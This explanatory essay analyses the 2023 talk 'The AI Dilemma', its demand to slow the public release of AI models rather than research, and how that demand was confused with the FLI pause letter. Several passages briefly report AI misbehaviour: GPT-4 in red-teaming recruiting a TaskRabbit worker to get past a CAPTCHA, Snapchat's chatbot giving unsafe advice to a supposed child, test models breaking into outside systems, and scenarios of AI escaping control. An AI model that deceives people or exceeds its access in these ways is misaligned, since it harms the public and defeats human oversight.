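# "The AI Dilemma" (2023) and its demand to slow the public release of AI, not the research

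## What the talk of March 2023 asked for

"The AI Dilemma" is a talk about large language models, the AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next and that power products such as ChatGPT. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, two founders of the Center for Humane Technology, a US nonprofit, gave it to invited audiences in early 2023. They mainly asked companies to release such models to the public more slowly (the release demand), and said they did not want research to stop. People soon confused this request with the call for a pause in training that the Future of Life Institute published later in March 2023 as "Pause Giant AI Experiments" (the pause letter).

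### The speakers and the showings

Both men came to the subject from social media. Harris had been a design ethicist at Google. NBC News's *The tech watchdog that raised alarms about social media* reports that he started the Center with Raskin and Randima Fernando in 2018, and the Milken Institute's biography *Tristan Harris* dates his warnings about social media to 2013. The Center reached a wide public through *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary, which 100 million people had watched by the time Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak introduced the two speakers in San Francisco. Raskin used AI himself. Since 2017 he had worked on the Earth Species Project, which uses AI to decode animal communication, and he told the audience that he had recently built himself a Spanish tutor with ChatGPT in about 15 minutes.

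In an April 2026 podcast (transcribed in The Singju Post, 2026), Harris described how the talk began. In January 2023, he said, friends who now worked at AI labs called to warn him that a jump in capabilities was coming and that the race between the companies was out of control. They wanted his help raising awareness. At first he wondered whether there weren't already a thousand people working on AI safety. He and Raskin then interviewed what he calls the top 100 people in AI and turned the results into slides.

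The slides were shown to heads of institutions and large media organisations in New York, Washington and San Francisco, according to the podcast notes to the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023). The Washington event, which The Information covered on 10 March, was an invitation-only evening at the National Press Club with around 100 guests. The San Francisco showing, on 9 March, is the best known because the Center filmed it. The description under the video, the Center's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), calls it a private gathering of technologists and decision-makers able to influence the future of large language models.

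The San Francisco showing was on 9 March, five days before OpenAI launched GPT-4. The Center released the talk as a podcast on 24 March and as a video on 5 April. The pause letter became public in late March, so anyone who dates the talk by the video will put it after the letter and may take it for a comment on the letter. The right date was easy to find. Boing Boing's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a post of 31 March, stressed that the talk was from 9 March and that parts of it were already out of date. But most of the audience came later. On its own page about the talk, *The AI Dilemma*, the Center for Humane Technology claims 3.6 million views, and an undated copy of the YouTube page shows 3,390,320, all of them after the letter.

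### Training, research, internal use and release

The demand to slow public release makes sense only if one distinguishes between several things a company does with a model such as GPT-4.

Training is the computing process that produces a model, so OpenAI had to train GPT-4 before it could test or sell it. Research includes studying the trained model. For GPT-4, OpenAI brought in a "red team", a group that acts as an adversary to find a system's weak points. Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little* reports that the team found the model, left unchecked, would hire an unwitting worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs site, to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. OpenAI fixed this and other problems before the launch.

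Internal deployment is a company's own use of a model that it has not released. An OpenAI programmer's use of GPT-4 to write code for the firm in January 2023 would have been an example. Public deployment, or public release, means making a model available to the public. For GPT-4, this began before the official launch. Microsoft confirmed on 14 March that its new Bing chatbot, which outsiders had been trying out since February, already ran on the model. A company can release a model as a separate product or put it inside something that people already have on their phones. A developer can go further and publish open weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone can then run or alter the model, and the developer cannot take the weights back.

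### The line of thought

Harris and Raskin based their hour-long talk on three rules of technology. The first is that whoever invents a technology uncovers a new class of responsibilities. Raskin's example was the right to privacy, which he said nobody needed to write into law until mass-produced cameras came onto the market. The second is that a technology that confers power starts a race. The third is that if the racers do not coordinate, the race ends in tragedy, and no single player can stop it.

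Harris used social media as the precedent, calling it humanity's "first contact" with AI, since the software that picks the next video for a TikTok user is a simple AI that predicts what will keep that person scrolling. He blamed it for addiction, polarisation, shortened attention spans and the breakdown of democracy, among other things, and concluded that "humanity lost". Critics have attacked this sweeping claim, but his narrower point about timing matters more for the release demand. Harris argued that no one could repair the damage afterwards because social media had become "entangled" with everything else, including teenagers' standing among their friends, the work of journalists, election campaigns and even economic output. Large language models were the second contact, and he wanted rules in place before the same thing happened again. On this account, the trouble starts when a product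 spreads through society, so release is the natural stage to slow down.

The two speakers thought the companies were rushing AI to the public. Harris said that Facebook had taken four and a half years to reach 100 million users, Instagram two and a half years, and ChatGPT two months. Microsoft had just begun to build its chatbot into the Windows 11 taskbar. He attributed the hurry to a race in which each company feared that a rival would take its place if it held back.

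The example that people remembered was a chatbot built on ChatGPT, which Snapchat, a messaging app popular with teenagers, had added about a week earlier at the top of users' lists of friends. Raskin had tried it that same day while posing as a girl about to turn 13. He told the chatbot about a man 18 years older who was taking her on a romantic trip out of state, and it replied that this sounded like fun. When he asked how to make her first sexual experience special, it advised her to wait until she was ready and to practise safe sex, and it suggested candles or music. One staged conversation cannot show how often a real child would get such answers, but it does show that nobody had dealt with a very obvious danger before release. Raskin was not the only one to notice. *Press & Media*, the Center for Humane Technology's press list, includes a *Washington Post* article of 14 March by a journalist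 with whom the chatbot had chatted about "booze and sex".

Harris and Raskin also told the audience that they would not discuss the "AGI apocalypse", in which an AI becomes smarter than people in all areas, improves itself and pursues a badly worded wish with lethal results. Raskin called that a "significant and real concern". Harris still quoted a survey figure about human extinction near the start of the talk and again near the end. But the case for slower release rests on harms that don't require superintelligence, such as scams with cloned voices, automated hacking and chatbots that compete for intimacy with their users.

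### The release demand, phrase by phrase

The demand takes up a few sentences shortly before the end of the talk. The transcripts in circulation come from third parties and contain errors. One prints "parental low key" where Raskin evidently said "in loco parentis", and another, *The Ai Dilemma* (Harris and Raskin), omits the speakers' names. The two versions agree on the core of the demand, and the one with names attributes the passage to Harris.

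Harris said that he and Raskin had made dozens of phone calls with "all the top AI safety people that we know", and that everybody told them slowing the public release of AI would help the most. That is a strong claim of consensus, and listeners had little way to check it. Harris did not name the people they called, say how many there were, or explain how they were chosen. It is safest to treat the demand as a view common among their contacts, many of whom worked in the industry.

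Harris said it would help most to "selectively slow down the public deployment of these large language model AIs". "Selectively" implies that some releases could go ahead as before, but he never said which. His remark that companies should not "shove" such systems into products like Snapchat suggests that he was thinking partly of the users and the setting.

Harris and Raskin wanted to slow the public release of AI, not to stop it or withdraw existing products. ChatGPT could have stayed online. Some listeners wanted more. Hilary Sutcliffe, who advises an AI initiative at the Carnegie Council, came away from the video convinced that companies should take their chatbots off the market until they could prove them safe. In *Large language models don’t need a pause on research* (2023), she called for "an immediate product recall".

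Harris took most care over the words "public deployment." A little earlier, he had compared public deployment to testing nuclear weapons above ground, which governments gave up by treaty while keeping the weapons. Right after making the demand, he said, "This is not about stopping the research," and added that the demand did not rule out building AI. He answered the worry that a slower America would lose to China by saying, "You can still do your research as fast as possible." He said a company could do less public deployment and keep its lead.

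Together, these sentences do not limit training. Harris did not use the word there, but a company cannot build a large language model without training one, and he had said that AI development now happened inside the big labs. The sentences do not limit internal deployment either, but neither speaker discussed it, so this was more an omission than a decision. A lab could have trained a much larger model than GPT-4, had its own staff use it, and still complied fully with the demand about public release.

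### The proposals that came with it

Harris wanted to reverse the burden of proof. He said that nobody loads an untested airplane with passengers, and that drugs can have effects their makers did not foresee. If engineers do not know what a system can do, the public may presume that it is "not necessarily safe until proven otherwise", and its makers should have to show that it is safe. The Center's podcast notes mistakenly put the onus on the makers of AI "to prove its danger". In the talk, Harris clearly wanted to lift that burden from citizens.

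Raskin added two measures that he said other people had suggested, both in response to a leak. Thirteen days before the talk, Facebook's parent company had offered a model to researchers who filled in what he called a perfunctory form, and within days someone had posted it on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The first measure was a "know your customer" rule, like the one banks follow, which would require a company to know who it is giving access to a new model. The second would make the developer of a model liable for what people do with it after a leak, just as a parent pays when a child breaks something in a supermarket.

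Liability was the proposal most closely tied to the release demand. In June 2023, after a meeting with President Biden, Harris told NPR that talk of ethics "will get bulldozed" by the incentive to deploy quickly. In the interview, carried by Connecticut Public as *Takeaways from the roundtable with President Biden on artificial intelligence* (2023), he argued that making companies liable for the harms that follow from releasing a big model could slow the pace of market development. The talk had not spelled out this mechanism, in which the prospect of damages would make a company reconsider a release without any official having to forbid it.

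The other two proposals concerned how to reach a decision. Since no company could leave the race on its own, Harris called for a negotiated agreement among the companies and compared it to nuclear de-escalation. He made the same argument on NBC on 22 March. When the presenter Lester Holt asked whether a chief executive could realistically pause, Harris replied, according to the transcript in *AI ‘race to recklessness’ could have dire consequences*, "It's not realistic to ask one company." He again pointed to the nuclear test ban treaty.

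Raskin wanted a national televised discussion between the heads of the major labs, leading safety experts and civic figures. He modeled it on a panel that ABC broadcast in 1983 after *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans saw. This may be the weakest of the proposals. The Connector's *Clowns to the Left, Jokers to the Right*, a newsletter piece of April 2023, called the ABC panel a "whitewash" and noted that many of its guests came from the national-security establishment, including Henry Kissinger and Robert McNamara. It argued that Americans had not needed a film to demand a halt to the arms race, since the nuclear freeze movement had brought a million people to New York's Central Park the year before. That history is debatable, but the criticism fits Raskin's plan fairly well, because his panel would also have included insiders, the heads of the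 labs.

When the Center posted the video in April, it added a request that members of the public consider calling their political representatives to ask for hearings on AI risk and for "adequate guardrails".

### What Harris and Raskin left open

The release demand would have been hard to turn into law because it did not define which systems it covered. Harris spoke of "these large language model AIs" and set no threshold of size or ability. The talk's label for the technology, "Gollem-class AIs", also covered systems that make images and sound. It is unclear whether the demand would have applied to a small model in a spelling checker or to a new version of a chatbot that was already public.

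He gave no time limit either. "Until proven otherwise" could mean a month or decades. Regulators can keep airplanes and drugs off the market, but neither speaker proposed a regulator for AI. A negotiated agreement would have needed someone to convene it and someone to notice when a company cheated.

The hardest gap to fill is what would count as proof of safety. Earlier in the talk, Harris said researchers had told him that no technology existed for finding out what else these models could do. If that was right, no maker could have met a strict standard, and slowing releases would have meant stopping them. A loose standard might not have slowed them at all, because OpenAI could have said that GPT-4 already met one, since it had hired a red team and fixed what the team found. Aviv Ovadya, who served on that team, thought this was not enough. Platformer reports that he argued developers should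 also find out before a release how a model would affect schools, journalism or military operations, and should bring in experts from those fields to prepare. Harris's remark about drugs that have "interaction effects with society" suggests a standard like Ovadya's, but Harris did not say how anyone would test for such effects before the public had the product.

Harris more or less conceded all this when he told the audience that he and Raskin did not know the answers and had called the meeting "to start a conversation".

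## The case for slowing release, and the objections to it

Harris and Raskin did not set out their case as a formal argument, but its parts are easy to pull out of the talk:

1. Once a society depends on a technology, governments find it very hard to regulate.
2. The makers of large language models discover some of the models' abilities only after release.
3. Makers of drugs and aircraft have to test them before the public uses them.
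4. Public release resembles above-ground nuclear testing, which countries agreed to stop.

So companies should slow the public release of large language models until they can show that the models are safe.

The first two premises together form a problem that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that a young technology is easy to change but nobody yet knows what harm it will do, and that by the time the harm is clear, change is slow and expensive. Slower release prolongs the period when change is easy, but it is not enough by itself to show what the harm will be.

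Harris somewhat overstated the first premise, because late regulation is possible. In December 2025, Australia began barring under-16s from holding accounts on the main social media platforms. But a generation of teenagers had grown up by then, which is roughly Harris's complaint.

Harris and Raskin supported the second premise with several examples. As models grew, they suddenly became able to do arithmetic, or to answer questions in Persian though they had been trained to answer only in English. On tests of theory of mind, the ability to model what someone else is thinking, GPT had almost reached the level of a nine-year-old. Researchers had noticed this only the month before, about two years after the ability became available. 100 million people already had ChatGPT when it was discovered to be good at research chemistry.

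Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo disputed some of this in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), arguing that many sudden jumps come from the scoring, because all-or-nothing marks hide gradual improvement. Their argument doesn't refute the premise, which requires only that abilities are discovered late, not that they grow suddenly. But theory of mind is an odd example to use in arguing for slower release. It went unnoticed for two years because nobody ran the test, which a researcher with access could have done before the public used the model.

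The comparison with drugs also suggests a model that Harris did not draw from it, in which companies release AI in steps and somebody outside the company can stop them at each one. Drug makers test a drug on people before they have proved it safe. They give it to a few dozen volunteers, then to hundreds, then to thousands, and a regulator can stop them at each stage.

The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty banned tests in the atmosphere but allowed them underground. It reduced fallout, but the United States carried out more tests after signing than before. By analogy, slowing the release of AI would protect the public from its harms but let the race to develop it continue. Limiting release does have the practical merit that outsiders can check compliance. Other countries could detect an atmospheric test from far away, and anyone can see that a company has put a chatbot on the market, but outsiders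 cannot easily see a training run.

### "Half of AI researchers"

In the talk's most widely repeated line, Harris said that half of all AI researchers put the odds of human extinction "from our inability to control AI" at 10% or more. He told the audience this twice, and asked who would board a plane if half of its engineers gave it those odds of crashing.

The number comes from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) by AI Impacts, a research group. It contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two machine-learning conferences in 2021, and 738 (17%) replied, some only in part. A subset were asked the question Harris used, which was how likely they thought it was that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%. According to Sundin's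 *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* (2023), 162 people answered this question, and 81 of them said 10% or more. Harris's "half of AI researchers" were those 81 people, and he left out disempowerment.

According to The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (2023), the technology journalist Kara Swisher challenged Harris on the figure in an interview, objecting that it came from a survey without peer review and from a single question with "around 150 responses". Harris replied, "Don't trust one survey."

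Harris kept using the plane comparison. On 24 March 2023 he, Raskin and the historian Yuval Noah Harari opened an essay in *The New York Times* with it. In a passage reprinted in Lohre's *Living with Artificial Intelligence, Great read about our future*, they wrote that "over 700 top academics and researchers" had taken part in the survey and that half of them saw a 10% or greater chance of extinction or disempowerment "from future A.I. systems". But 738 people answered any part of the survey, and the wording about future AI in general belongs to a related question, which 149 people answered with a median of 5%. The essay therefore attached the 10% figure to the wrong question.

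Another AI Impacts question supports a more careful claim. Asked about the long-run effect of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction. NBC used this figure. In the transcript posted as *Video Link*, the presenter says "nearly half" and "extremely bad outcome", and Raskin, asked for his own view, says he doesn't know.

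Sundin's main criticism, that 162 answers from 4,271 people make a response rate of 4%, misunderstands the survey's method. Katja Grace explains in an *FAQ* on the method (2025) that AI Impacts assigned most questions to a random fraction of the respondents so that it could ask more questions. The 162 were therefore a random sample of those who took part, not the few who felt strongly enough to answer. Chance could still move "half" by about eight percentage points in either direction.

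The survey's main weakness is that 83% of the researchers invited never replied, and they may have thought differently. Grace has some evidence against a large bias, mostly from the larger 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. The invitation did not mention risk, and respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as everyone else. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. So Harris described the evidence badly, but his number was roughly right for researchers who answer such surveys.

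A newer survey seems to suggest the opposite. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses from summer 2024. An open question asked what worried respondents most about AI, and only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Another 4% named alignment and control, which is one reason Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* warns against relying on the 3% alone.

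The two results are compatible, since a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry most about fraud. The newer survey is also no stronger than the older ones, because only about 4% of the people invited gave usable answers. But O'Donovan and colleagues fairly object to the older surveys' assumption that people who build AI are especially good at forecasting it.

Even if the extinction figure were exact, it would give little support to the demand for slower release. An AI that escapes human control could do so from a laboratory before anyone had released it. Refusing to use a chatbot would not protect a person from such an AI, whereas a passenger can avoid a plane crash by refusing to board. The survey question was also about future advanced systems, while Harris wanted to slow the release of the chatbots of 2023.

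The researchers also disagreed about whether AI progress should slow. When AI Impacts asked them in 2023 what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, 35% chose slower than the current speed and 38% chose faster. People inside the companies now give similar odds of extinction without linking them to the release of products. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Hubinger, of Anthropic, put the odds of extinction within a decade at over 10% and said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Holding back products would not produce that plan, though it might allow some time to look for one.

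Answers like those O'Donovan and colleagues collected would have supported Harris's case better. Malicious use, misuse and misinformation mostly begin when people gain access to a model, and he wanted to slow public release.

### Would a slower America lose to China?

Harris expected the objection that slowing releases would make America lose to China, and he and Raskin gave three answers. First, they argued that reckless release would itself make America lose, because it would leave the country with an "incoherent culture" in which democracy does not work. Second, they said Chinese companies often copied American ones and gained most from open models, so fewer American releases would slow them down too. Third, friends had told Harris that the Chinese government considered large language models unsafe and kept them from its own population. Raskin said this was because nobody there could stop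 a model from talking about Tiananmen Square.

The third answer went out of date within six months. Baidu released its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users a week after the San Francisco showing, and opened it to the general public on 31 August 2023 with the government's approval. Rules that had come into force that month require security assessments for many public services, but exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public. China had in effect adopted Harris's distinction between research and release, partly for censorship, and its companies still closed much of the gap with American ones. This is some evidence for his claim that a country can restrain release without slowing its research.

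Events supported his second answer for a time. In November 2023 the Chinese startup 01.AI released a model that used the architecture of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. A year later Reuters reported that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had built a military tool, ChatBIT, on an early version of Llama. Meta said that this broke its terms of use, which shows how little such terms can prevent once the weights are public. Products that keep their weights private may also help competitors catch up. In January 2025 OpenAI told the *Financial Times* it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models.

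By 2026 American companies were also using open-weight models published by Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company relied on Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. If an American company holds back a product now, its customers can download a Chinese model instead.

The "lead over China" that Harris hoped to maintain can mean a lead in what a country's best laboratories can do, or in how many people and businesses use its models. Slower release need not do much harm to the first, but it reduces the second every month. Harris had the first in mind, and his argument doesn't show how to protect the second.

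His first answer, about democracy, is the hardest to test. The talk made one dated prediction, that 2024 would be "the last human election", after which whoever had more computing power would win. The Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security studied that year's American election and found no evidence that AI-made disinformation had measurably changed the result. The prediction also covered later elections, and slower damage to public trust would not show up in a vote count. Still, the argument requires that releasing chatbots weakened American democracy enough to put the country at a disadvantage against China, and nobody has shown that it did.

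### Learning from release, and the LLaMA leak

OpenAI had published the opposite case two weeks before the San Francisco showing. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (February 2023), its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that a gradual transition to very powerful AI is better than the sudden one the public would face if a company kept its models to itself for years. He thought releasing a series of improving models would let people and institutions see what is coming, adapt to it and write rules while the stakes are still fairly low, and would let the company learn from its mistakes.

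This objection uses Harris's second premise against him. If makers discover an AI's abilities only after release, delaying release also delays that discovery. Snapchat's chatbot could be an example, since outsiders exposed its advice to a supposed 13-year-old soon after it went public.

But a tester paid to pose as a child for an afternoon could have found the same problem before the launch. Gradual release helps only if the steps are small and someone can stop between them. When a product spreads as fast as ChatGPT did and competitors hurry to match it, institutions have little time to adapt. OpenAI spent about half a year on testing and safety work between training GPT-4 and launching it, which suggests that a slower pace was workable. Altman's argument is stronger if release works like a drug trial, starting with some testers, then expanding to a limited group of users and finally to everyone.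 Harris's word "selectively" leaves room for this kind of staged release.

The proposal depends on keeping research access separate from public release, which Meta had just failed to do. Meta announced LLaMA, the model whose leak Raskin had described, on 24 February 2023, in versions with up to 65 billion weights. It was meant for researchers only, but a download link was on 4chan about a week later. By the middle of March, hobbyists were running LLaMA on ordinary laptops, and a team at Stanford had used the smallest version to build Alpaca, a ChatGPT-like assistant, for less than $600. Stanford soon took its public demonstration of Alpaca offline, but nobody could recall the copies of LLaMA that people had already downloaded.

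Meta meant to share the model only with researchers, but it reached the public. The "know your customer" rule that Raskin relayed would not necessarily have prevented this, because an approved researcher can leak a file as easily as anyone else. What the researcher receives matters more. OpenAI's outside testers used GPT-4 on the company's own systems and never held the weights, so they could not leak them. A developer can keep research separate from release while a model stays on its own computers, but once it sends out the weights, that separation depends on the discretion of every recipient. Meta soon stopped trying to keep the two separate, and in July 2023 it published Llama 2 for almost anyone to use, including most businesses.

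### The danger in training itself

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, was one of the safety experts Raskin wanted in his televised discussion. Yudkowsky thought that even a pause in training asked for too little. In *Time* on 29 March 2023, under the title *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*, he argued that the likeliest result of building an AI much smarter than people, under anything like current conditions, is that everyone dies. He thought a laboratory might cross a critical threshold without noticing, and that such an AI would not stay confined to computers for long. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with air strikes on data centres that broke it if nothing else worked. (The Daily Beast turned these into "theoretical nuclear strikes".)

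If Yudkowsky is right, the demand to slow release targets the wrong stage, because a company could comply fully and still kill everyone with an unreleased model. The 2026 incidents in which models under test broke into outside systems were far less serious, but they show that a model can harm the public before its release.

Harris could have answered that he was talking about other harms, which had already begun and do not require a superintelligence. A better reply follows from his own account of the race. Products bring in revenue and investment that pay for the next training run, and they frighten competitors into hurrying. Slower release would therefore have slowed training somewhat, even without a ban. This argument was plausible in early 2023, when ChatGPT's success had just set off the rush. It is less convincing once investors will pay for training before a product is released, or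 once a company can use its unreleased models to help build their successors.

### Who keeps the unreleased models

Harris told his audience that he did not want "five people at five companies" to decide the future for everyone. But if those companies keep training models and release less, they end up with abilities that nobody else has. Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, made this objection to AI licensing proposals in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (July 2023). He argued that keeping powerful models from the public would concentrate power in the companies and governments that still had full access to them. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, slightly more researchers named the concentration of power as their greatest concern than named existential risk.

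The best reply to Howard is that ordinary public release doesn't spread much power either. A subscriber to ChatGPT can use the model on OpenAI's terms, and OpenAI can change the terms or withdraw the model. Only open weights give power to the public, and that includes people who run scams with cloned voices. Someone who accepts Harris's reasons for slower release but shares Howard's worry would want outsiders to be able to inspect the models that companies keep for themselves, which the talk did not ask for.

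## How the demand was merged with the pause letter

The pause letter made news on 29 March 2023, nearly three weeks after the San Francisco talk and a week before the Center for Humane Technology posted its video. Harris and Raskin had both signed the letter. After that, the two demands were easy to confuse, although a company could have met either one without meeting the other.

### The order of events

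The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from powerful technologies, dated its letter 22 March and planned to publish it after an embargo. But according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), someone shared the text on social media too early, and people maliciously added false names before the institute was ready. *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* and TechCrunch covered the letter on 29 March.

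By then *The New York Times* had published the essay by Harris, Raskin and Harari, which appeared on 24 March and took the talk's argument to a general readership. In a passage preserved in The New York Times' *Yuval Harari on Threats to Humanity Posed by A.I.* (2023), they point out that biotech labs cannot release new viruses to impress their shareholders. In the same way, they argue, AI systems "with the power of GPT-4 and beyond" should not become entangled with billions of lives faster than cultures can safely absorb them. The passage repeats the demand to slow release and adds a rough threshold. Fortune's report the same day (2023) also focused on how fast companies were deploying AI.

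The two thresholds were easy to confuse because the letter's wording, "more powerful than GPT-4", was almost the same as the essay's. But the essay's threshold included GPT-4, the model people were arguing about, and the letter's did not. The order of publication is also easy to get wrong, because the letter is dated before the essay, although most readers could see the essay five days before they heard of the letter.

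### What each demand would have stopped

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) mentions deployment once, in a complaint about an "out-of-control race to develop and deploy" ever more powerful systems, but it does not call for slower deployment.

| | Release demand | Pause letter |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Public deployment of large language models | Training of new AI systems |
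| Threshold | None, though the slowdown would be selective | Anything more powerful than GPT-4 |
| Duration | No fixed term; makers should first show that a system is safe | At least six months |
| Enforcement | A negotiated agreement among the companies | A public, verifiable pause by all key actors, or else a government moratorium |

The letter's demand is more precise than the one in "The AI Dilemma", but less precise than it looks. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, pointed out on the day the letter came out that it did not define the "power" of a model or say how anyone would verify a pause. The institute's FAQ later suggested measuring power by the amount of computation used in a training run, but gave no figure. The six months were not a firm limit either. The FAQ concedes that the reforms the letter wanted would take longer, and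 the letter says that people should develop powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive. Harris had wanted the same burden of proof to apply at release instead of during development.

"The AI Dilemma" and the pause letter both blamed a race between companies. The letter also called for liability for harm caused by AI and for ways to track leaked models, and Raskin had raised liability and leaks in the talk.

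GPT-4 shows how the two demands differed. If OpenAI had accepted the release demand on 9 March, it would have held GPT-4 back instead of releasing it on 14 March. The word "selectively" would have left OpenAI some room to argue, but a more capable model going into a chatbot with 100 million users was an obvious case for delay. Meanwhile, its staff could have kept studying the model, used it for their own work and begun to train its successor.

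If OpenAI had ignored the talk and accepted the letter on 29 March, it could have kept GPT-4 on the market, where it had been for two weeks, since the FAQ says that the pause did not cover systems already in use. It could also have expanded GPT-4's use through its newly released plug-ins, which connected the model to other services on the internet, because the letter did not restrict them. OpenAI would only have had to delay training a more powerful model. A company spokesperson said at the time that it was not training GPT-5, according to a news report excerpted in OODA Loop's *In an Open Letter, Tristan Harris, et. al. Call for a Pause* (2023). So the letter would have constrained OpenAI little in its first weeks, and less than any rival that was trying to overtake GPT-4 by training a larger model. The release demand would have constrained OpenAI and Microsoft most, because they were launching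 the products.

A person can consistently want both a pause and a slower public release. Marc Rotenberg, the president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, signed the letter, and in the same week his organisation asked the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, to stop new GPT releases. That complaint was closer to the release demand than the letter was. It also named an authority that might enforce the demand, which Harris had not done.

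### Misreports of the letter

The letter was simplified in much the same way as the talk. It states that it "does not mean a pause on AI development in general", and it called on developers to work on making existing systems more accurate, safe and transparent. Kahn's article in *Fortune* explained this correctly, under a headline about a "6-month ban on creating powerful A.I." Two days later, the headline of Mollman (2023), *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development*, dropped "powerful", though the article's first sentence specified that the pause concerned advanced systems. The summary on the Harvard Kennedy School's *Harvard professor says government should pause scary development* omitted the limit entirely and described the signatories as wanting an immediate pause on "the development of artificial intelligence".

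People who knew the letter well also described it as if it covered release. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had advised the institute on the text. In the World Economic Forum video *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About*, he complains that some people say the letter bans AI research. He then describes it as a pause on the "development and release" of more powerful models. But the letter's terms would have allowed a lab that had finished training such a model before the pause to release it during the pause.

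Casey Newton made a similar mistake in Platformer at the end of March. He accurately described the letter as calling for a pause in developing larger models, but then took comfort in the thought that no larger models would come out during the pause, and ended by defending "slowing down the release of larger language models". Harris had asked for nearly that in the talk, but Newton was defending the letter. His inference does not really work, because OpenAI had taken about half a year to get GPT-4 from training to launch, so a six-month pause in training would mostly have affected products due after it ended.

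### How the talk and the letter ran together

The two demands began to blur before the letter was in the news. NBC News opened its written report of the interview with Harris and Raskin with the warning "We need to slow down", but did not say what should slow down until the quotations further down. There, Harris said he was happy to see AI in research labs, applied to specific problems such as cancer, but objected to "an arms race to deploy AI to every human being on the planet". In the broadcast, Lester Holt asked about "a pause", while Harris's comparison with the test ban was about what countries "deploy". NBC reported him fairly, but a viewer who remembered only "slow down" and "pause" would have found both ideas in the headlines about the letter a week later.

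OODA Loop, a news and analysis site for technology and security, merged the two more directly on 8 April. Its headline made Harris the leading voice of the letter: "In an Open Letter, Tristan Harris, et. al. Call for a Pause". The writer, Daniel Pereira, chose this emphasis deliberately. He thought "the real headline" was that Harris, whom his readers might not know, had signed, and he said that Harris's name gave the letter instant credibility. He quoted the letter's demand correctly, but he also wrote that Harris had "followed up" the letter with the essay in *The New York Times*. That reverses the order in which the public saw them and makes an essay about deployment look like a commentary on a pause in training. No one has shown that Harris led the effort. The FAQ says that the institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with experts and the heads of several AI-focused organisations,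 whom it does not name, and that the other signatories first heard of it when they were asked to sign. TechPlugged, a minor technology site, got the order right. Its *Tech Leaders and AI Experts Call for Six-Month Pause* says that the essay had come out the week before and that its three authors were "fellow signatories".

On 13 May, Fox News published a long radio interview with Harris, Fox News Rundown Extra's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which has the same title as the talk. Its introduction describes the letter, which it calls a "6-month pause on AI technology development", and says that Harris signed it, but doesn't mention the talk. Each statement about Harris is true, but a listener who knew nothing else would assume that "The A.I. Dilemma" was about the pause.

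The most confused account is in The Daily Beast, which returned to the subject after Harris attended a Senate meeting on AI in September 2023. The article describes the letter as a demand for a "six-month hiatus on AI development" and says that Harris and his team gave the talk a month later. It then dates the *New York Times* essay to some weeks after the talk. In fact, the talk came first, followed by the essay and then the letter. The article's order presents the talk as part of the campaign for the letter and rules out the possibility that the speakers had begun with a different request.

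Even so, none of these outlets claimed that Harris and Raskin called for an end to AI research in the talk. Such reports seem rare. The usual mistake was to leave out the release demand and cite the pause letter instead.

Hilary Sutcliffe, by contrast, understood that a company's research and its products are separate, and that the talk was about the products. She wrote her call for a product recall on 26 April, after the letter had been in the news for four weeks. She described the letter carelessly, as a "six month pause in the research" proposed by "tech developers". She also wanted to go well beyond the talk's demand for slower releases. She argued that three companies only had to take down some software, which would be far simpler than Toyota's recall of 8.1 million cars. The products could come back once regulators, companies and civil society groups had agreed on what was acceptable.

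### What the speakers contributed

Harris supported a pause in training by signing the letter that asked for one, but he did not call for a pause in "The AI Dilemma". The other signatories included Raskin; Wozniak, who had introduced the talk; Harari, who had co-written the essay; and Jeff Orlowski-Yang, who directed *The Social Dilemma*. Harris and Raskin both gave the Center as their affiliation. A reporter who saw these names together had good reason to think they belonged to one campaign.

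The Center for Humane Technology did little to correct that impression. Its press page lists three articles about the letter among the Center's own media coverage, between the essay of 24 March and the video of 5 April, without noting that they concern a different demand. The text posted with the video didn't explain the difference either, though it called for hearings and guardrails rather than the pause. The speakers also kept their earlier emphasis on deployment in some places. When they gave a later version of the talk in June, the Aspen Ideas Festival said it was about "the deployment of tools like ChatGPT".

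On 9 March Harris had said that companies could continue research as fast as possible, but by the end of the month he had signed a letter calling for a pause in their largest training runs. These positions are hard to reconcile completely, since a lab that cannot train its next model is not doing research as fast as possible. Harris may have changed his mind after GPT-4 was released, or he may have regarded slower release as the minimum and been glad to support anything stronger.

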